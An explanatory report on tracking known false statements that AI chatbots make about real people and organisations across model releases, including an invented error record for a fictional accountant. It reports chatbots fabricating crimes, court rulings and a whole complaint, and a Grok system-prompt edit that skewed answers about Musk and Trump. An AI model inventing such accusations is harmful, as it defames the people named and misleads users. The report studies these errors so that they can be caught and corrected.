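# Tracking whether known factual errors about people and organisations persist across AI model releases

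## How AI systems come to say false things about real people and organisations

A large language model is a program that produces text, and products such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude use one to answer questions. Many of these questions are about an entity, meaning an identifiable person or organisation. Some of the answers are false, and a few do real damage. For example, chatbots have falsely described a whistleblower as a convicted criminal and an aviation teacher as a terrorist. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counts nine defamation claims over AI output that had reached US courts by June 2026.

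A false statement about a real person or organisation becomes a known error once someone has reported it to the developer and someone has checked it against evidence. Developers often replace their models, and a known error may persist in the new model, disappear, or disappear and return a model or two later. Tracking known errors means recording each one and checking which of these has happened each time the developer releases a new model.

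### From a question to an answer

A model handles text in small pieces, roughly words or parts of words. It computes a probability for each piece that could come next, given everything in the conversation so far. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that hold what the model has learned. No single weight corresponds to a given person, and the model has no entry for that person that an engineer could open and correct.

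A model chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose that after the words "In the bribery case, the mayor was" a model gives "a witness" a probability of 0.8 and "convicted" a probability of 0.1. About one answer in ten will then wrongly say that the mayor was convicted, and the model will choose the details that follow (the court, the sentence, the year) to fit that claim.

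Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) partly explains why a model answers a question when it lacks the information to do so. It examines the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, and describes a circuit, on by default, that makes the model reply that it has too little information. A question about someone prominent in the training text, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a "known entities" feature, which suppresses that circuit. A question about the unknown name Michael Batkin leaves the circuit on, and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

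The same misfire can happen without any interference, when a person's name is familiar to the model but nothing else about them is. If so, the most exposed are people and organisations of middling prominence, such as local politicians, regional companies and minor authors. Their names occur often enough to be recognised, but facts about them are rare, which makes a model more likely to guess. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so this misfire explains some invented claims, but perhaps not most.

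### The layers of an AI product

A chatbot's answer depends on the developer's instructions, retrieval and an output filter as well as the model's weights, so an error can come from any of these. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) describes ChatGPT as a stack of models and filters, and other chatbots are built similarly.

Instructions, usually called the system prompt, are text that the product places before the user's question. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* explains that in the Claude apps this text supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour. Updates to it do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. Anthropic has included a notice in one such prompt about events later than the model's training data, and the notice is the model's only source for them. Without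 it, the model answers questions on the subject from its weights alone.

Instructions can also distort a model's answers about people, without any retraining. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found a sentence in its system prompt instructing it to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. That one sentence had changed Grok's answers about both men. Fortune (2025) reported that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

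Retrieval means looking up documents, usually by web search, and giving them to the model before it answers. Developers add it because training data stop at a fixed date, the knowledge cutoff. But models do not search for every question. Anthropic, for example, tested its models on more than 600 prompts about the US midterm elections, partly to see whether the prompts triggered a search. A model may therefore use the web to answer a question on one occasion and rely on its weights alone on the next. Search can also introduce errors from the web. A BBC journalist published a spoof ranking of technology reporters by how good they were at eating hot dogs. Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours, according to the interview in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Retraining takes longer than that, so the false ranking probably reached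 them through search.

The output filter comes last and stops certain text from reaching the user. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped responding whenever a conversation involved one of a few names, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Ars Technica found that the same names worked normally in OpenAI's API. The block was in the app, so other software could still output any false claims held in the model's weights.

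Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was also on that list. ChatGPT had said that Hood was jailed for bribery, when Hood had in fact exposed the bribery. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026), a law review article by a retired Texas judge, gives Hood's account that version 4 of ChatGPT dropped the falsehood and correctly described Hood as a whistleblower. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI settled the matter in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements, and that by the middle of that year Hood's name alone halted the chatbot. Both accounts may be right, since the first concerns the model and the second concerns a filter applied to it. A user who typed Hood's name into the app in late 2024 and got an error message could not have known whether the model's weights still held the bribery story.

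### What a new release changes

A release is a new model, or a new version of a model, that a developer puts into use in place of or beside an older one. The developer may train the old model further, so the new weights start from the old ones and keep much of what they hold. The developer may instead train a model from random starting weights, though often on much of the same text. Or it may leave the weights alone and change retrieval, instructions or filters, so the product behaves differently under the same model name.

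Outside testers often cannot tell which part of an AI system caused a change in its answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC, compares two rounds of BBC tests about six months apart. ChatGPT ran on the GPT-4o model both times, though the BBC had moved from the enterprise version to the free one. The BBC could not name the underlying model for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, in either round. Any change in Copilot's answers might have come from new weights, a better search index or a rewritten prompt.

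A complaint about false statements can also continue after a product is renamed. The activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google concerns false accusations from both Bard and Gemini, according to *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

Older versions, meanwhile, stay in use. According to a system prompt Anthropic published, four Claude models are available at once, one of them with an identifier dated October 2025, and users can switch between models mid-conversation. A single chat may therefore contain answers from two models, only one of which makes the error. Downloadable models are even harder to retire. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone with a copy can keep running it indefinitely, and the developer cannot correct or recall it.

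### Four kinds of error

False statements about entities arise in different ways, and the way matters for tracking because it suggests which layer to look at.

AI systems invent some false claims outright. In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. The summary named the radio host Mark Walters as the defendant and accused him of embezzling the foundation's money. As Browning recounts, Walters had no part in the case, which had nothing to do with embezzlement, and had never held any post at the foundation. When Riehl asked for the complaint, ChatGPT made up a complete one, with a wrong case number.

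An AI system can say something false about a person by combining true facts about two people with similar names. Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran who teaches aviation and trades as "The Aerospace Professor". Jeffrey Leon Battle went to prison after trying to join the Taliban. In 2023 Microsoft's search engine Bing, which used a language model to write summaries, described the professor's career accurately and then added the other man's prison sentence: "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Quinn Emanuel traces the libel to the word "however", which joined the two biographies. Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations* quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who knew of no other website that connected the men, so the error probably arose in the summarising and not in the sources.

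In *Battle v. Microsoft*, Battle used Bing's form for reporting concerns and received a case number. According to the complaint, the damaging results were removed at various times but reappeared under different web addresses or attached to Battle's autobiography. A lawyer's letter of 23 June 2023 gave Microsoft until 3 July. On 7 July Battle sued for $25 million and, according to the research project Knowing Machines, also asked for removal of the false information "in perpetuity". No court tested the allegation that the results kept returning, because the judge sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024. A year later Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, found nothing on the docket to show whether the arbitration had finished. If the passage came and went as Battle alleges, it did so within weeks, which suggests that changes in search results are a more likely cause than a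 new model.

A model can also accurately repeat a false source. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, Grok told several users that a man named Edward Crabtree had disarmed a gunman. Ahmed al-Ahmed had disarmed the gunman, and Crabtree was fictional. The German broadcaster DW traced the story to an obscure website registered in Iceland hours after the attack. Startup Daily reported that over the next hour or so, Grok began to give sometimes one name and sometimes the other, and that it later described the Crabtree story as fake news. Information Age noted that even then, Grok occasionally credited Crabtree. The error became less common within a short time, apparently without a new model release.

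Some of the false things AI systems say were once true. In the EBU study, a Dutch broadcaster asked Copilot in May 2025 who the pope was. Copilot named Francis and, in the same reply, gave the date of his death more than five weeks earlier. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, separates outdated answers from hallucination, which it defines as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input text. It gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place. That answer is wrong but consistent with the training data. The distinction helps engineers decide whether to supply newer facts or discourage guessing, but it does little for a person whom a model still describes as facing a criminal charge that prosecutors have dropped.

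Some errors are hard to classify. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the entrepreneur Sergii Grybniak of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. A court found only that Grybniak had failed to register the sale, and the parties settled the rest without an admission. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that Grok's output attributed a finding of securities fraud to "a federal court ruling". The source and the accusation were real, but no court had found fraud. The error could be classed as invention, but most of the sentence would pass a fact-check, which makes the false part easy to miss.

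### Why a better average settles nothing for one person

Models improve on average. In the BBC's two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. However, someone whom an older model falsely accused of a crime can't infer from this average that newer models no longer repeat the accusation.

In an invented example, a developer asks an old model and a new one the same 1,000 questions, each about a different person. The old model gets 100 wrong and the new one 60, so the error rate falls from 10% to 6%. One of the old model's errors was to call Maria Keller, an accountant, a convicted fraudster. Anywhere from 0 to 60 of the new model's errors could be repeats of the old model's, and the rest would be about people the old model got right. The error rates therefore don't show whether the new model still calls Keller a fraudster.

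| Old errors repeated (*k*) | New errors (60 − *k*) | Share of the old 100 that survive | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60% | 6% |
| 45 | 15 | 45% | 6% |
| 0 | 60 | 0% | 6% |

The average is the same in every row, but the share of old errors that survive ranges from none to more than half. If all hundred errors were known, that share is the persistence rate. It describes the hundred errors as a group, so with *k* at 45, Keller's chance of still being called a fraudster is 45% only if her error is as likely to persist as the others. The average also gives a wrong birth year the same weight as a false conviction, so the 40 errors that drop out of the total could all be birth years.

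To find out whether the new model still produces the false claim that Keller is a convicted fraudster, testers have to ask it about Keller more than once. Suppose the claim appears in one answer out of five. A tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing the error, and one who asks ten times still has an 11% chance (0.8^10). If 10,000 people ask once each, about 2,000 of them will read the false claim.

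## Recording a known error, and what software bug tracking offers

Before testers can check whether a new model repeats an error about Maria Keller, someone has to record what the old model got wrong, the evidence that it was wrong, and the questions that produced the error. Software developers have long kept similar records of bugs, and much of their practice also applies to false statements about people.

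### From a complaint to a known error

Suppose Keller writes to the developer that its chatbot calls her a convicted fraudster. This is a complaint, which may be right or wrong. If an employee checks the chatbot's answer against evidence, such as a criminal record certificate, and finds the answer false, the complaint becomes a confirmed falsehood, also called a known error. If the employee can then get a particular release to repeat the claim, the falsehood is also reproducible in that release.

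An error can be recorded as known even if nobody can reproduce it. If a model makes a claim in one answer out of 500, a test of 50 answers will miss it about 90% of the time, yet the claim could still harm Keller if the one user who saw it worked at Keller's bank. The developer should keep the record and test for the error again in the next release. However, the persistence rate counts only errors present in the older release, so it excludes any that nobody has managed to reproduce. Reproducing an answer also doesn't show that it is false, since models repeat true claims that their subjects dislike.

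The difficult cases mostly arise when the developer tries to confirm a complaint. If a former employee accuses a company director of harassment, the director denies it and no court has ruled, the developer can't confirm that the accusation is false. *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, the help page for OpenAI's removal form, says that OpenAI judges accuracy from what the person sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". Often, though, a developer can confirm something narrower. If the chatbot reported that a tribunal had found against the director, the developer can check whether any such ruling exists, and an invented ruling is a known error whether or not the harassment occurred. Grok's "federal court ruling" of fraud against Sergii Grybniak was an error of this kind.

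The accusation stays on file as an open complaint. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to restrict their use of contested data while they check it. If they conclude that the data is accurate, the ICO still recommends recording that someone challenged it and why.

A quashed conviction is a harder case, because the claim was once true. Suppose a court convicted a nurse in 2016 and an appeal court quashed the conviction in 2024. "The nurse was convicted in 2016" is still accurate as history, but "the nurse is a convicted criminal" has been false since 2024. The ICO's *Use accurate personal information* states that information does not become inaccurate because of facts that did not exist at the time, and gives the example of a news archive, provided readers can tell that it is one. But people read a chatbot's answer as a description of the present, so an answer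 that gives the conviction and leaves out the appeal misleads them. The ICO notes that UK law counts data as inaccurate if they are "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact".

The developer should therefore record the claim as false from the date of the appeal ruling. The claim is a known error even if the model's training data end in 2023, before the ruling, because the definition depends on the facts and not on whether anyone is to blame.

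If a chatbot calls Keller a mediocre accountant, Keller may disagree, but no certificate can prove the opinion false. The ICO accepts records of opinions as long as they make clear that they are opinions and, where appropriate, whose. A chatbot can easily get the attribution wrong. "Several clients have called Keller careless" is a factual claim about clients. If the chatbot made the clients up, the developer can record the invented attribution without deciding whether Keller is careless.

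Some people want a true fact removed. OpenAI accepts requests about information that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, so a surgeon complaining about an accurately reported suspension from twenty years ago would use the same form as Keller. Privacy law may oblige the developer to act on the surgeon's request, but the suspension is not a known error. If the developer recorded it as one, every later model that correctly mentioned the suspension would be counted as repeating an error, which would raise the persistence rate.

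When two people share a name, a statement that is true of one can be false of the other. Jeffrey Leon Battle received an eighteen-year prison sentence, but Jeffery Battle, the aviation teacher, did not. A record therefore has to identify its subject by more than a name, for example by occupation, place and year of birth. If a user types only the name and the model accurately describes the convicted man, with enough detail to tell the two apart, the answer contains nothing false about the teacher. The statement about the prison sentence is an error if the answer combines the two men's careers or if the user asked about "The Aerospace Professor".

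Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, face the same difficulty. They can merge two entries that refer to one person or company, but the ordinary interface offers no way to undo a merge. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) therefore warns them never to merge entries based on similar names alone.

### The life of a software bug

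*Revealing Task Driven Knowledge Worker Behaviors in Open Source Software Communities* (2017) describes the usual path of a bug report. A user or developer who finds a bug reports it to a tracking system such as Bugzilla, where the report starts with the status "new". Once the team confirms that the bug is new, it assigns a developer, who tries to fix the bug or passes it to a colleague. The report ends up as "resolved", with one of several labels: "fixed", "duplicate" (an earlier report covers the same bug), "invalid" (there is no bug), "wontfix" (the team has decided to leave it) or "worksforme" (the developer could not reproduce the bug). If the bug was fixed, the team verifies the fix and closes the report, but may reopen it if new problems turn up.

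Most of these labels suit false statements about people. A report of the surgeon's suspension as an error would be "invalid", because the suspension is true. Two users' reports of the fraud claim about Keller would be "duplicates", though these are harder to recognise when the claim is worded differently. "Worksforme" is less trustworthy, because a developer who tries Keller's question only once will probably get a harmless answer and close a valid report.

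A team reopens a bug that it closed on a mistaken basis, and the report has to go through the whole sequence again. *Anvaya* (2015), a study that reconstructs such sequences from a tracking system's logs, found one group of bugs that teams had reopened after wrongly marking them as duplicates. Teams also reopen bugs that were hard to reproduce at first, when they have more information. *Debt-Prone Bugs* (2017) cites earlier research showing that reopened bugs take longer to resolve, especially those reopened several times. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, a reopened bug keeps its original number. A developer that tracks false statements should also keep the original number, because anyone counting recurrences would miss the fraud claim if it came back in a later model under a new number.

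A regression test is a test that developers rerun on each release to check that something they once repaired still works. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database program, don't consider a reported bug fixed until they have added new test cases that would reveal it. This rule has produced thousands of tests over the years, and the main test suites must pass on several platforms before each release.

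SQLite's developers also work through a checklist of about 200 items by hand before each release, and add items as they discover new problems. They have kept this step manual because the person running an item sometimes notices a problem even though the test passed. An automated check for the fraud claim about Keller would pass an answer that accused her of tax evasion instead, but a person reading the answer would notice the accusation.

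Fixes often fail even when programmers can read the code they are repairing. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) examined fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for post-release bugs were incorrect and affected users. Developers who had never touched the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes. An incorrect fix may leave the old bug in place or create a new one, so these percentages don't measure how often old bugs return. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues studied sequences in which fixing one regression introduces another.

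Yin and colleagues found that 39% of fixes for concurrency bugs were incorrect, the highest rate among the common bug types. These bugs depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, so they can appear in one run and not in the next, and a programmer who sees a clean run after a fix can't tell whether the fix worked. A language model's false statements can likewise appear in one run and not in the next.

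### A complete error record

An error record is the stored entry for one known error. The example below is for Maria Keller, and everything in it is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 0417 |
| Entity | Maria Keller, born 1971, accountant in Marrenfeld. Not the novelist Maria Keller. |
| Core claim (FALSE) | Keller has a conviction for fraud. |
| Correct facts | Keller gave expert evidence at the 2019 fraud trial of a client's director. The court convicted the director. |
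| Evidence of falsity | Criminal record certificate of 2 February 2026, showing no convictions; judgment of 14 May 2019, naming Keller as a witness. An employee checked both on 5 February 2026. |
| Complaint | 30 January 2026, through the web form, with a link to a chat of 28 January |
| Prompts | A: "Who is Maria Keller, the accountant from Marrenfeld?" B: "Has Maria Keller of Marrenfeld ever been in legal trouble?" C: "Write a short profile of the Marrenfeld accountant Maria Keller." |
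| Model version and settings | Model 1.0, build of 12 January 2026; English; default randomness; web search off; system prompt of the consumer app |
| Layer at fault | Weights. The claim appears in 60 of 300 answers with search off, in 57 of 300 with the system prompt also removed, and in 3 of 300 with search on. |
| Severity | High: false accusation of a crime against a private person |
| Threshold | Present if more than 2% of answers assert the core claim |
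| Fix | Further training on correct answers about Keller, released in Model 1.1 on 10 March 2026 |
| Regression test | Prompts A to C, 100 answers each, on every release |
| Status | Reopened 4 September 2026 |

The test history belongs to the same record and gains at least one row with each release.

| Release | Date of test | Answers with the false claim | Reproduction rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
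| Model 1.0 | 6 February 2026 | 60 of 300 | 20% | Present |
| Model 1.1 | 9 March 2026 | 0 of 300 | 0% | Absent |
| Model 2.0 | 4 September 2026 | 27 of 300 | 9% | Present (recurrence) |

The record separates the core claim from the wording Keller first saw, because the next model may change the details. The chat of 28 January may have described a two-year sentence for embezzling from a charity, and the next model may drop the charity but keep the conviction. The record dates the evidence separately because a certificate shows only that Keller had no convictions up to the day it was issued. The correct facts also suggest how the error may have arisen, since Keller's name and the word "fraud" appear together in reports of the trial. Brian Hood's connection to a bribery case was similar.

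The version field must be more exact than the name a user sees. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff of several AI developers. The developers pointed out that a name like Claude covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, an API or another company's product. To fix a flaw, they need to know the model, the version, the route of access and the user's location. Most of the reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

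To fill in the layer, the developer has to run the same prompts with parts of the product switched off. In Keller's case the claim still appeared without search and without the system prompt, so it came from the weights. It nearly disappeared with search on, presumably because the model had accurate pages about Keller. If the claim had appeared only with search on, the developer would have looked for a false web page. A thorough tester would give each setting its own row in the history, since a release can pass with search off and fail with it on.

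The developer set the threshold before testing. Otherwise someone under pressure to release Model 2.0 could look at 27 false answers out of 300 and decide that 9% was good enough. Severity helps the developer decide which records to work on first and whether a recurrence should delay a release.

### Where the likeness to software fails

When SQLite returns a wrong result, a programmer can usually find the instructions responsible, change them and explain why the change works. A model has no equivalent instructions for what it says about Keller. The layer field narrows the search to one component of the product. If that component is the weights, the developer can only change the model's behaviour indirectly and test again.

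SQLite's developers can also rely on getting the same output from the same input. They run whole test suites once with certain speed improvements on and once with them off, and treat any difference in the results as a bug. A language model would fail that check. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(why) is my prompt getting worse?*, argue that regression testing has to change fundamentally for language models, because correctness means something different for them, small changes of wording affect the output, and the output varies from run to run. They reached this view through a case study of software that uses language models to detect toxic text. Providers often update such models silently, so an outside tester may not know there is a new version to test.

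Users can also prompt the model to repeat the fraud claim in countless ways. They may ask for a list of Marrenfeld's best-known criminals, or paste in Keller's CV and ask whether to hire her. This difference from software is partly one of degree, because a database also accepts an unlimited variety of input. SQLite's developers deal with this by fuzzing, which means using a program to generate hundreds of millions of odd inputs a day. They keep the inputs that exposed bugs and rerun them. An AI developer could similarly generate thousands of questions in which Keller might come up.

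A person or another model would still have to compare each answer with the core claim. Most fuzzers look for crashes and similar failures, which a computer can detect by itself, but a model's claim that Keller is a fraudster causes no such failure. SQLite's developers also know that their tests reach every branch in the core code, in both directions. Nobody can make a comparable measurement of the ways a conversation might lead to Keller, so "absent" means only that the error did not appear for prompts A to C under the recorded settings.

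The most important difference for tracking is that a new version of SQLite consists of the old code plus some edits, while a model trained from random starting weights contains none of its predecessor's repairs. A repair to SQLite stays in unless a later edit undoes it, and the regression test is meant to catch that edit. If the developer of Model 2.0 did not repeat the extra training on Keller, the new model never had the fix. Developers used to ordinary software may expect a closed error to stay closed, but they have less reason to expect this of a model trained this way.

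SQLite's rule is still worth adopting, with a small change. An AI developer should not mark a known error as fixed until the prompts that test for it are in the set the developer runs on every later release, including releases that share no weights with the repaired model.

### What existing reporting routes store

Someone in Keller's position would probably start with the developer's form. OpenAI asks for the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's responses, links to the chats, detailed reasons, proof of identity and a contact address. That covers the entity, the complaint and some of the evidence. OpenAI does not ask for the model version, although it could presumably look this up from the chat link. The form is for personal data, so it is of little use to a company accused of fraud in a ChatGPT response.

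Whether a reported error gets corrected depends partly on what the developer can do. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says the company considers requests to correct false output in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". Anthropic promises a reasonable effort to correct false output about a person but warns that this may not always be possible, according to a copy of its policy at ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms. Google (2024) said that people could submit a request about Gemini through its help centre or use a reporting option in the menu below each response. Google's privacy notice of August 2026 still has an entry on getting inaccurate responses corrected.

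Published totals of correction requests show little about false output. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024. The company completed 75,560 of them at least in part, and its average response time was under 72 hours. The figures don't separate out requests about what ChatGPT said about people. OpenAI gives failure to verify the account as an example of why it denies requests, which suggests that many requests concerned users' own account details. Retraining a large model takes longer than three days, so few of those responses can have included corrections to a model's weights.

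Public databases record events, and few false answers qualify. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes the AI Incident Database as inspired by the CVE program, which assigns standard numbers to publicly known software vulnerabilities. The database is meant to make similar incidents less likely, and by 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a wrong chatbot answer is usually just a product error if nobody relies on it. The database would probably leave out the fraud claim about Keller if only she saw it, but would probably include it if a bank turned down her loan because of the claim and a newspaper covered the story.

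The entry would then have a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the source documents, and tags for the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed party and the system. The standard fields don't include prompts, a reproduction rate or results on later releases. The database does have a category for repeats, called "variants", which are separate events with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Suppose Keller lost another loan because of Model 2.0. Before recording this as a variant, editors would have to decide whether a new model under an old brand name is the same system. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change substantially and keep its name.

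The database's editors carefully distinguish complaints from confirmed falsehoods. They use words such as "allegedly" in titles for claims in a pending lawsuit, and they continue to treat the conduct as alleged after a settlement without an admission. They revise or remove an entry when later reporting undermines its basis.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that relies more on automation. Its entry on Robby Starbuck's suit, *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods*, contains a summary and a justification for calling the case an incident, both labelled as AI-generated, along with a set of categories and a list of news articles. The summary states as fact that Bard produced false and damaging statements about Starbuck, when the court in Delaware had only allowed the case to proceed. This is a problem for anyone using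 the register to track errors about named people. The categories also give the affected party as "general public".

The reporting scheme closest to an error record began as a proposal for reporting flaws in general. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a paper with 34 authors that calls for standard flaw reports and a central body to pass them to everyone affected. Each report would identify the system and describe the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates, with timestamps and tags that help the recipient set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, they recommend also measuring how often the bad output appears in response to relevant prompts. This measure is close to a reproduction rate, which has no set place in any of the forms and databases described above.

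Longpre and colleagues built a working version called FLARE-AI. Their survey found that existing forms differ widely. One of OpenAI's has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. FLARE-AI requires 6 fields, offers up to 30, and produces a file that other organisations' software can read. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It was then a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take part.

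One of its connections is to the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearing house for software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review each report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies where warranted, and can issue CVE numbers. This process suits a security weakness that many products share, but a false statement about one accountant seems unlikely to receive a CVE number.

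FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. The person who files a report controls it and chooses who receives it. This protects privacy, but it leaves no central file where anyone could add the results for Model 1.1 and Model 2.0. The developer is the obvious candidate to keep this test history, since only the developer can test a model before releasing it.

### The privacy cost of the record

Record 0417 lists Keller's name, year of birth and home town alongside an accusation of fraud. A developer with thousands of known errors would hold thousands of such records, many of them linking private people to serious crimes. If the file leaked, some readers would believe the accusations, particularly if whoever copied it had dropped the column headings. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of flaws would attract attackers looking for unrepaired weaknesses. In Keller's record, they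 would find three prompts that anyone could use to produce screenshots of a chatbot calling her a criminal.

Recording an error could also reinforce it. In an archived policy, Anthropic gives a report of inaccurate output as an example of the feedback it may use, with the user's authorisation, to train and improve its services. Such reports are useful for training, but if a developer put the raw text of complaints into the training data, the next model would learn from even more documents in which Keller's name appears next to the word "fraud". Developers should keep error records out of the training text, except for corrected answers they have deliberately written.

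Keeping a permanent record of a falsehood is also a somewhat uncomfortable response to a person who wants a company to stop repeating it. The ICO accepts records of mistakes, provided they are not misleading about the facts. Its example is a misdiagnosis that stays in a patient's notes after doctors have corrected it, because it explains the treatment the patient received. The ICO adds that keeping the mistake and its correction on file may be in the person's own interest. By this reasoning, Keller's record is acceptable if it marks the core claim as false wherever the claim appears. OpenAI already keeps a comparable audit record of each erasure request so that it can verify that it complied.

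For Keller, the practical case for keeping the record is stronger than the regulator's general case. Without the record, the developer would not have known that the fraud claim had returned when it released Model 2.0. Keller would have learned of it from a client or a bank, and would have had to send in her certificate again.

That argument justifies keeping only what the test needs. The developer can delete the copy of Keller's identity card once it has confirmed who she is. It can store names and claims in one restricted file and test results in another, so that most staff see only that the error in record 0417 is present in Model 2.0. Full anonymity is impossible, because the tester has to put Keller's name in the prompt. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to describe harmed people by group where a name adds nothing, and a developer can follow that advice when it publishes totals. An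 outside tester also has to send each prompt about Keller to the servers of the company under test, so a tester who checks five companies' models sends the question about her legal trouble to all five.

A developer could also ask the person what they want. Some people in Keller's position would want every future model tested, while others would prefer that the company kept nothing about them. The ICO notes that people have no automatic right to erasure just because data are inaccurate, but says it is good practice to consider such a request. If Keller asks for deletion and the developer agrees, it should tell her that it will no longer check new models for the claim.

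## When two false answers are the same error

Nobody can call an error persistent without a rule for when two false answers contain the same error. In the invented record 0417, the fraud claim about Maria Keller returned in 27 of Model 2.0's 300 answers. Those answers would have differed from one another and from the chat Keller first complained about, so someone had to decide that they all contained the same error. A stricter reader might have counted none, and a more lenient one 40.

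### Four possible rules

Suppose Model 1.0 gave this answer: "In 2019 a court convicted the Marrenfeld accountant Maria Keller of embezzling from a charity."

Under a same-words rule, a later answer repeats the error only if it contains all or most of the original false sentence. A computer can check this instantly, and nobody can dispute whether the words match. But a model may never produce the same sentence twice, even within one release, so the rule would miss a paraphrase such as "Keller stole from a charity, and a Marrenfeld court found her guilty in 2019". It could also wrongly count a denial, because "It is untrue that in 2019 a court convicted the Marrenfeld accountant" repeats most of the original.

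Under a same-proposition rule, two answers match if each implies the other, so a reworded error still counts as the same error. However, the details of an invented conviction tend to vary. If Model 2.0 changes the year to 2021 or the charity to a hospital, the proposition is different and the old error counts as gone.

A same-core-claim rule ignores such details and counts the later answer as the same error if it repeats the damaging claim in the record, here that Keller has a conviction for fraud. A conviction for embezzling from a hospital in 2021 would count, but one for drunk driving wouldn't. The difficulty is that someone has to write the core claim, and a broader claim matches more answers. "Keller has a criminal conviction" would also cover the drunk driving.

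A same-entity rule counts any damaging falsehood about Keller as the same error. This is probably closest to Keller's own view, since she wants the chatbot to stop defaming her, whatever the accusation. But a developer that had completely removed the fraud claim would get no credit if the model now falsely described her as bankrupt, and its engineers couldn't tell from the count whether their repair had failed.

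### The answers in Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a US activist known for opposing corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, quotes enough answers with their dates to try out the four rules. No court has yet tested these allegations, though Google has not argued that the answers were true.

Starbuck says that in late 2023 Bard, Google's first public language-model chatbot, was describing him as an admirer of the white nationalist Richard Spencer. Bard cited articles, videos and two books, all of which Starbuck says it made up. On 13 December 2023 he posted about this on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and emailed a Google employee who had contacted him. On 8 February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. Starbuck posted again two weeks later, and his lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July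 and 12 August 2025.

The suit concerns 22 later statements, dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025. Starbuck attributes the first 15 to Gemma, the next six to Gemini and the last only to "Google AI". He describes Gemma as a chatbot powered by Gemini. Google also publishes a family of downloadable models called Gemma, and the complaint gives no version numbers, so it is unclear how closely the Gemma and Gemini systems in the suit were related.

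On 14 August, Gemma allegedly said that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault and harassment. It named two accusers in one answer and a third in another, and Starbuck says none of these women exists. On 15 August, Gemma said he was in Washington during the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and it repeated this on 19 August (20 August in the complaint's own list) and 21 August. It cited different supposed evidence each time, first a video of Starbuck addressing protesters, then mobile phone tracking data, then an image of him in a doorway of the Capitol. Starbuck says he was in Tennessee on the day of the riot.

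None of the 22 statements mentions Spencer. Starbuck says Google's products also linked him to "extremist figures", but he gives no date or wording, so the complaint doesn't show whether the Spencer claim continued after Bard. He argues more broadly that damaging falsehoods about him were constant from Bard to Gemini, which holds only under the same-entity rule. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1248* groups the answers in the same way, with one entry for Bard, Gemini and Gemma.

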